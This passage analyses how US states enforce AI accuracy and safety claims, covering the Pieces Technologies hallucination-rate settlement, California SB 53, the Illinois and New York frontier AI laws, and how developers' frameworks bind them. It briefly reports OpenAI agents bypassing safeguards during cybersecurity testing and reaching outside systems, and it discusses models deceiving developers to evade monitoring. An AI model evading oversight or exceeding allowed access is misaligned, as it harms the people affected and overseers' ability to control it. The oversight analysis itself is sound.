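Google settled that lawsuit anyway, agreeing in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over its handling of location, browsing and biometric data and related statements. Meta had agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over biometric data. Both cases combined deception and privacy claims, so they don't show how much a company would pay for a false statement alone. Two months after the Meta settlement, Texas settled a case about AI accuracy without a payment.

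### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that drafted summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

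A "hallucination" is false content that an AI system presents as fact. In a hospital summary, it might be an allergy the patient doesn't have or a drug nobody prescribed. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

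In September 2024, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his office's investigation had found these metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. His office did not publish a corrected rate or explain how it had checked the original one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it thought Pieces had miscounted its errors or had defined "severe" too narrowly. The finding was the investigators' own, and no court had tested it.

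Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate. The company said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own system for classifying errors by severity. No industry-wide system existed for errors in this kind of summary, and Pieces said it had spent several years building one. It also said that the agreement did not mention safety and that there was no evidence its products had ever put the public at risk.

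The two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise from the company to the state. Texas law requires a district court to approve it, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*. The company does not admit a violation by signing, but if it later breaks the assurance, the state can use the breach as initial evidence of a DTPA violation, which the company must then answer.

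Under the assurance, if Pieces uses a metric to advertise its product's output, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the product. The assurance lasts five years, compared with the usual 20 for an FTC order, and Pieces said the state could end it after one year on request. Pieces paid no fine, although the DTPA allows up to $10,000 per violation.

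The disclosure term avoids the problem that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. The state could check whether Pieces had published its definition and method, so a judge would not have to decide what makes a good test for hallucinations. But Pieces could keep using a narrow definition if it disclosed it, and each hospital would have to judge whether the resulting number was useful.

### How a definition can change an error rate a hundredfold

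The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI product writes 100,000 hospital summaries, and its maker calls an error "severe" only if it would probably have caused serious injury. The maker finds one and advertises a rate of 1 in 100,000. A reviewer reads the same summaries but counts every made-up diagnosis, drug or allergy as severe. She finds 100, so her rate is 1 in 1,000, though both counted correctly under their own definitions.

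The choice of summaries can have the same effect. Suppose the reviewer keeps the maker's definition but reads only the 1,000 summaries written for intensive-care patients. If the one severe error is among them, she also gets a rate of 1 in 1,000. An intensive-care doctor might find that rate more relevant than the hospital-wide average. But a single error is weak evidence, and the next 1,000 summaries might contain none.

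A rate of "1 per 100,000" also means little unless the reader knows the unit. If each summary has 20 sentences, one severe error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 summaries. Pieces said it had produced 5.4 million summaries. A rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries would mean 54 severe errors, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times worse than advertised, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random summaries would have about a 90% chance of finding no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, she would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work. A company could use software to pick out suspicious summaries, but the rate it measured would then depend on how many errors the software missed.

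AI developers face the same choices when they measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A refusal rate of 99.9% depends on which requests the testers used and whether they counted a partial answer as a refusal. A settlement like the one with Pieces would require the developer to explain those choices whenever it advertised the figure. Enforcers and outside researchers need that explanation to argue about whether the choices were reasonable.

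### State advisories and later lawsuits

Some attorneys general have published advisories explaining how existing law applies to AI. In April 2024, five months before the Pieces settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published its *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, which gives examples of claims that would be unfair or deceptive if a company had not tested and verified them. They include claims that an AI system is as accurate as a human, is free from bias, or is "not susceptible to malicious use by a bad actor". An AI developer would be making a claim similar to the last one if it advertised that criminals could not get past its model's safeguards.

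The Massachusetts advisory also describes it as unfair and deceptive to sell an AI system that is not robust enough to work properly outside a testing environment. It treats this as a breach of warranty, the assurance that a product is fit for its purpose. A company could therefore break the law without advertising a specific accuracy figure, whereas the FTC's case against Workado depended on the 98.3% the company had published.

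California's attorney general issued two advisories on 13 January 2025, one for businesses generally and one for health care, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025). The general advisory lists falsely advertising an AI system's accuracy as a possible violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. New Jersey's attorney general also issued guidance that winter, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025).

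None of these advisories accused a particular company or created a new offence, but they could affect later cases. Civil penalties in Massachusetts depend on whether a developer should have known its claim was illegal, which would be harder to deny if the claim was untested and of a kind listed in the state's advisory.

In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the same statute it had used against Pieces. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while failing to protect users from its harms. The state also says that chatbots without adequate safeguards can give inaccurate or harmful information to users who haven't been told of the risk. "Reliable" is vaguer than the number Pieces advertised, which investigators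 could check, so Texas would first have to establish what the word led users to expect.

WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that eight other states sued OpenAI that month. California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Like the Texas and Oregon lawsuits, these were new cases based on allegations, and no court had made findings in them.

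Penalties may be worth little if a company has run out of money. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which had run the chatbot platform Character.AI, to raise concerns about its privacy and safety practices. They pointed to the many private conversations the company still held. The notice was not a finding against the company.

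## What SB 53 requires, and how a breach would come to light

California can use its general consumer laws against any business, but it wrote SB 53 for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The act's official summary omits "comply with", but the section that creates the duty includes it, and the penalty section also covers non-compliance. California can therefore sue a large developer for departing from its own framework, whether or not anyone relied on the framework.

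### Which developers and which risks

The act applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it later, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

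A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also have a framework, and only they can owe the act's civil penalty. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue therefore faces no penalty under the act for ignoring its duties. California might still pursue it under the "unlawful" prong of the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, but the act does not address that option directly.

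The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

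- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack might fall outside this definition if a criminal closely directed the model through every stage, because a human would have been supervising the model. The act also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, and from the federal government's lawful activity. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

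California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it cannot change them itself.

### The framework and the report on each model

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework;
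2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
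7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to using outside testers, but sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A framework that described using them only occasionally might therefore be acceptable, though one that didn't mention them would be deficient. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

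A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model.

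These summaries need not include much detail about elicitation. A developer could report that a model stayed below the company's hacking threshold without stating how many attempts the testers allowed, unless the omission made the report misleading. A developer also has to publish a report only if it makes the model available to third parties for use, which excludes models it uses only internally or shares mainly so that others can evaluate them.

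### A missing document, a false statement or a broken framework

A large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish a compliant document or send one to the state. The attorney general could prove many such cases by comparing the company's website with the act's list of required contents. If a developer released a model in March and published the required report in April, the attorney general could prove the violation from the dates alone.

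A developer can also owe a penalty for a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it has implemented and followed its framework. This resembles deception under Section 5, but the attorney general does not have to connect the statement to a consumer or a purchase. A false assurance in a letter to a government official could violate SB 53 even if no customer saw it. The argument that chatbot users don't read safety documents would therefore help a developer less here than in an FTC case.

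SB 53 does not define "materially", and Section 5's focus on the consumer's choice may not fit. A court would therefore have to decide whose judgement the statement must be capable of affecting. It might ask whether the truth would have mattered to officials or members of the public assessing the developer's risks.

SB 53 is more forgiving of honest mistakes than Section 5. A statement does not violate the act if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely announced that a model had passed its tests, without asking whether anyone had run them, would not be protected. A developer that based its statement on careful tests, and learned only later of a technique that revealed more of the model's abilities, would have a good defence under SB 53, but the FTC could still challenge the statement as false.

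The third kind of violation, failing to comply with one's own framework, requires no false statement. If a framework promises an outside review before every release, a developer that skips one to meet a deadline violates the framework even if it admits this in its transparency report. The good-faith exception would not help, because it covers only statements. A developer that reasonably but wrongly believed the review had taken place could avoid liability for saying so and still be liable for the missing review. How much an attorney general can do with this power depends on which commitments in a framework are definite enough to violate.

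### One million dollars per violation, but how many violations?

A court sets the penalty for each violation according to its severity, up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so a customer or competitor who discovers a breach can complain to the state but cannot collect the penalty. The act does not authorise the attorney general to block a release or order a developer to run a missing test, so the state would have to use another law to do either.

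The act also makes failure to report a critical safety incident a ground for a penalty, but it does not explain how to count violations of any kind. Suppose a developer's framework promises a hacking evaluation before each release. In January, its managers decide to stop running that evaluation to save time. The company releases four models during the year, each with a transparency report stating that the company followed its framework.

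The developer could argue that it made one decision and committed one violation, for a maximum penalty of $1 million. The attorney general could count a broken framework and a false statement for each of the four models, making eight violations and a maximum of $8 million. The state might also allege that each report was a deficient document, raising the maximum to $12 million, though the developer could object that this penalises the same sentence twice.

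For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue and $12 million is 2.4%. The percentages are smaller for larger companies. The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing breach of an order as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such provision. A court could treat that omission as a reason not to count each day separately, while still counting each model as a separate violation.

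The enacted text of SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, with no higher maximum for repeat offenders. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same cap. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* instead reports fines of up to US$10 million for repeated violations, but a developer could owe that much under SB 53 only if a court found at least ten violations. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation, but amendments cut that to $1 million.

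### What the state would learn, and from whom

The attorney general's first evidence would come from public documents. Anyone can compare a developer's framework with its transparency report for a new model and check whether the report mentions each assessment the framework promised. An omission might be innocent, since the report contains only summaries, but it would give investigators a reason to ask for the underlying records.

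Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office too. The Office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rule would violate SB 53.

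Only four kinds of event qualify as critical safety incidents. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out such deception.

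Serious events could therefore go unreported. MLex (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed incidents, which it called a "warning shot", in which its agents bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity testing and accessed outside computer systems. If an intrusion like that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 might require the developer to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

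Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the Office in writing. For a model that stays inside the company, these summaries may be the only regular account the state receives. They are confidential, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The act expressly lets the Office pass incident reports to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear how easily the attorney general's lawyers could use one to begin a case.

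California's Public Records Act does not give the public access to incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblowers' reports. From 2027, the Office will publish annual information about incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn that a developer reported a dangerous incident but not which developer it was.

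Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer skipped a test. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish "covered employees" who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but is still protected if it turns out to be wrong. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

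SB 53 defines "covered employee" to include only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained a model but had no such duties would need to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The definition also does not mention outside contractors, who may do some of a developer's testing.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must update an employee who reports a concern every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An investigator who later obtained these records could see when senior people learned of a problem, which would make it harder for them to claim that a false statement was reasonable.

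A developer can redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could therefore ask for the full version, but nobody has to approve the redactions before publication.

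### Does anyone check the developer's account?

Under SB 53, a developer writes its framework, runs the tests and reports the results. No official or outside auditor has to confirm that the report is accurate. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the act does not let it inspect a company's test records. The framework must discuss the use of outside evaluators, and the transparency report must disclose how much they were involved, but a developer could meet both requirements while using very few. MLex described a growing view among policymakers that AI companies should not grade their own safety.

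The threat of penalties and the whistleblower protections partly address this criticism. If a developer cancelled a promised evaluation, several employees would probably know, and one might tell the attorney general. They are less likely to report a test that was run with too few attempts or poor tools, because they may not see it as a violation.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York rely on developers' own disclosures, while Illinois will require independent verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent duty in the California or New York law.

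### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer and almost the same list of framework topics. From 1 January 2028, large developers must comply with their published frameworks in Illinois too, and hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

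The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can impose security rules, such as limiting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read files on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and describes any material departures. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor conducted the audit.

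Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that fails to commission an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had run every evaluation it promised in its framework. But the auditor has no clear mandate to decide that those evaluations were too weak, because the audit measures compliance with the law and, through it, with the framework. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were not written for measuring an AI model's dangerous abilities. Wyndham's auditors, by contrast, could work from the card industry's detailed security standard.

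The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct pressure to report favorably, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. Publishing the report could limit that pressure by exposing careless work, as long as the developer doesn't redact what readers need to judge the audit.

### A regulator with rulemaking power in New York

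New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

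The amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework on the same ten matters. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A one-line answer that might pass in California would therefore be riskier in New York. The bill sets the same maximum penalties as Illinois, $1 million and $3 million.

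New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain.

The amending bill does not require audits. It creates an office, funded by fees on large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write regulations and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could, for example, try to require them to state how many attempts their testers allowed. It is less certain whether the office could require an outside audit, because the bill mentions reporting and publication but not audits.

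New York's office can also share summaries of internal-use risk with other parts of government, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. This makes it less uncertain in New York than in California whether enforcement lawyers will see the summaries.

### California prepares for auditors without requiring audits

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. The first, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, can assess the risks of AI systems, and is independent of the companies it reviews. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation over failings such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

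The final version of SB 813 is weaker than an earlier one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves out the commission and has the agency consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It expressly does not require developers to be audited. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

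SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. This may not help a developer accused of breaking its framework under SB 53, because the attorney general can bring such a case without alleging that the model harmed anyone.

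The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. People can report misconduct through the registry, and the state can remove an auditor or refer the matter to the attorney general.

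MLex expects these two laws to prepare the way for later audit requirements. Until California adopts such a requirement, its attorney general may get the most useful outside evidence from Illinois. Illinois will require a developer that uses the same framework in both states to publish an annual audit of whether it followed that framework, and California's lawyers can read that audit.

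## Which statements about testing SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes" how it approaches ten matters, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and to "comply with" that framework. These duties fit together awkwardly because a description is accurate or inaccurate, while compliance normally applies to rules. Suppose a developer's framework says its testers give each model 50 attempts at every hacking task, and the testers then give the next model 20. The developer has departed from its description, but whether it has broken the law depends on whether "comply with" covers descriptions.

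### Two readings of "comply with"

On a broad reading, a developer must follow every testing method in its framework until it publishes a change. The wording of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports this reading well. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a protocol is normally a procedure that people follow. One of the ten matters is internal governance "to ensure implementation of these processes", so the legislature seems to have seen the other nine as processes a company would carry out. The act also requires judges to construe it liberally. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature (2025) summarised it as requiring developers to "implement certain protocols" and disclose them.

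On a narrow reading, SB 53 binds a developer only to the commitments in its framework, and the rest of the framework serves to inform the public. A large developer's transparency report must cover the steps it took to "fulfill the requirements of" the framework, which suggests that only some of a framework's contents are requirements. The act's title includes the word "Transparency", and the legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. A judge who gave weight to that history might hesitate to treat every paragraph of a framework as a legal duty.

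The "light-touch" description doesn't settle the question, though. A law can be light-touch because it lets each company choose its own protocols, and still hold the company to them. The broad reading therefore seems better for sentences about method. But it can't cover everything in a framework. OpenAI's, for example, includes a passage on why building a nuclear weapon is difficult, which gives the company nothing to comply with.

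The narrow reading would also let any developer avoid the duty to comply by choosing its verbs carefully. OpenAI writes most of its testing section in the present tense, as in "models in scope of this Framework undergo a suite of scalable evaluations". If only sentences with "will" or "commit" counted as commitments, OpenAI could argue that it never promised to test its models. A judge would more likely ask whether an ordinary reader would take the sentence to mean that the developer does what it describes every time.

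Even on the narrow reading, SB 53 can make an inaccurate description illegal, because it separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But that rule excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and it is harder to apply to a description that was true at first. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts test its models, then stops using those experts six months later. On the broad reading, the developer breaks the law when it releases its next model without outside testing. On the narrow reading, the attorney general would have to argue that leaving the old sentence on the website was misleading, or find a newer false statement, perhaps in a transparency report.

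### Four kinds of sentence

How much a sentence binds a developer also depends on how definite it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its SB 53 framework, contains fixed rules, qualified standards, descriptions of usual practice, and passages that leave decisions to OpenAI's discretion.

| Kind of sentence | Example from OpenAI | What would prove a breach |
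|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment | A release date with no earlier test results |
| Qualified standard | "state-of-the-art evaluations" | Records of what the testers did, and expert evidence that better methods were available then |
| Description of usual practice | "we have treated models as crossing a capability threshold" when unable to rule it out | On the broad reading, a similar case in which OpenAI did otherwise; on the narrow reading, nothing, unless the description was false or misleading |
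| Reserved discretion | "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations" | Almost nothing, since OpenAI can choose not to run them |

The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters most for descriptions of usual practice. Under both readings, a fixed rule binds the developer and a statement that reserves discretion does not. A qualified standard probably binds the developer under both too, but someone still has to decide what the standard requires.

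Descriptions can be hard to classify, as OpenAI's example of treating models as having crossed a threshold shows. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", so it could argue that it was describing extra caution it had taken in the past and promising nothing about the next model. The attorney general could answer that a reader of a risk management document would expect the company to keep doing it. OpenAI's argument is stronger, because the sentence is in the past tense and introduced with "for example".

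Some sentences that look like loose descriptions contain a fixed rule. OpenAI writes that it compares test results with performance levels it has "pre-determined" to indicate a possible threshold crossing. It doesn't publish those levels, and it makes the final decision by holistic judgement, but "pre-determined" means that it chose the levels before it saw the results. If dated files showed that staff had raised a level after a model passed it, the attorney general could prove a breach without knowing what the right level was.

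OpenAI also says that it documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An investigator could ask for the document. OpenAI would be in breach if it had not written one, but might not be if it had written one with poor reasoning.

### When developers test, and how hard they try

OpenAI must test before deployment, which is a definite deadline, but the duty does not cover every model. The company applies its risk assessment to covered models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. A dangerous model used only internally could therefore fall outside the rule. OpenAI also mentions lighter tests of released models at "appropriate trigger points", which leaves the company to decide when a test is appropriate.

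Google DeepMind also keeps some discretion over its commitments. It uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. Under version 3.0 of its framework, these "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release, according to Stelling and colleagues. If new evidence undermined a safety case and the company left it unchanged, the attorney general would have to show more than the lack of an update to prove a breach. Google DeepMind also calls its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so it would be difficult to base a breach on one of them.

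Other companies have written firmer schedules. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for setting the frequency of its evaluations by both elapsed time and growth in computing power in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a May 2025 version that has since been replaced. Naver, a South Korean company, specified new tests every three months or when performance rises sixfold, and Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months. An enforcer could easily check the three-month and six-month limits, but the sixfold threshold is harder to apply because performance could rise sixfold on one test and barely change on another.

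Developers are less definite about elicitation. OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and also "science-backed evaluations", an even looser phrase that would rule out little except guesswork. Its statement about lower bounds is more useful to an enforcer because it concerns how staff interpret a result, which a decision memo would show.

### Whether testers switch off the safeguards

A developer usually trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and may add filters that block them. A test with these safeguards switched on measures the model and its protections together. Suppose a model could complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 90% of the requests at random. Testers who leave the safeguards on would record about 4%. A thief who stole the model's weights, or a user who got around the refusals, might get it to complete much closer to 40%.

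OpenAI says in its governance framework that it assesses both "a model's capabilities" and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but it doesn't say that testers remove the safeguards when they measure capabilities. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon and Microsoft promise to evaluate models again with safeguards in place. Those evaluations help show whether the safeguards work, but the promise doesn't by itself commit the companies to removing every protection for the earlier tests.

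If a framework doesn't say which version of the model to test, neither reading of "comply with" creates a rule about it. The attorney general could still argue that a capability test with filters running falls below a standard such as "state-of-the-art". That argument would be fairly strong if specialists agreed that tests with and without filters measure different things. If the framework required testers to use a version without refusal training or filters, neither side would need that argument, because the test records would show which version they used.

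### Whether outsiders have to test the model

OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". In its August 2025 framework, xAI writes that it "may also provide" vetted outside testers with unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework no longer commits the company to outside testing of safeguards, and they described Google DeepMind's use of outside advice on safeguards as optional. Any of these companies could release a model that no outsider had tested without breaking these statements.

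In one document, Anthropic says that it has "worked with a variety of independent organizations", including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR. The statement would be false if Anthropic had done no such work, but it isn't a promise that any of these organizations will test the next model. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes further, with a section on external review of Risk Reports that covers how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they receive.

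A company can make outside review a fixed requirement. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance" with its framework. An investigator could establish a breach by asking for the last audit report and checking its date.

### Stronger promises in a company's other documents

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy, much as OpenAI keeps its broader *Preparedness Framework*. A developer accused under SB 53 of breaking a promise in its voluntary policy would argue that the law covers only the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

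The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents and doesn't mention what a company calls it. Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* both contain documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI might find this reply harder to rebut than Anthropic would, because OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on deployment decisions.

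The companies' reading is still the more natural one. The act requires a developer to publish "a" framework on ten listed matters, and a company that clearly identifies one document for that purpose has told the public and the state which text it must follow. The rule against false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers its other policies, because it applies wherever a developer makes such statements. A testing claim in a voluntary policy can therefore be illegal if it is untrue, even if SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep using the testing method the policy describes.

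### What SaferAI measured

Stelling and colleagues did their assessment at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored each of the twelve companies from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The team scored "we may consider" lower than "we will", so the scores partly measure how firmly each company had committed itself.

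Marks for testing varied widely. OpenAI received 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft received 75%, but five companies received zero. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on how often they evaluate models. Anthropic had the top mark for letting outsiders repeat its tests, at 50%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

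Companies also rarely committed to numbers. Eight scored 10% or less for setting measurable risk thresholds, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Companies described how they keep their models secure more precisely than how they prevent misuse, with top scores of 74% and 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggested that this was because security teams had established practices to draw on.

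A framework that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So some companies were already writing firmer statements than most of their competitors, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

These scores don't measure how well a company tests its models. A developer could earn a high mark for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The assessment also didn't check whether companies did what their documents said. Stelling and colleagues noted that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its tests. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall, so readers may want to treat that ranking with some caution.

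OpenAI's 90% score for elicitation applies to its *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers elicitation much more briefly, so the detail that earned the score may not be in the text that California can most easily enforce.

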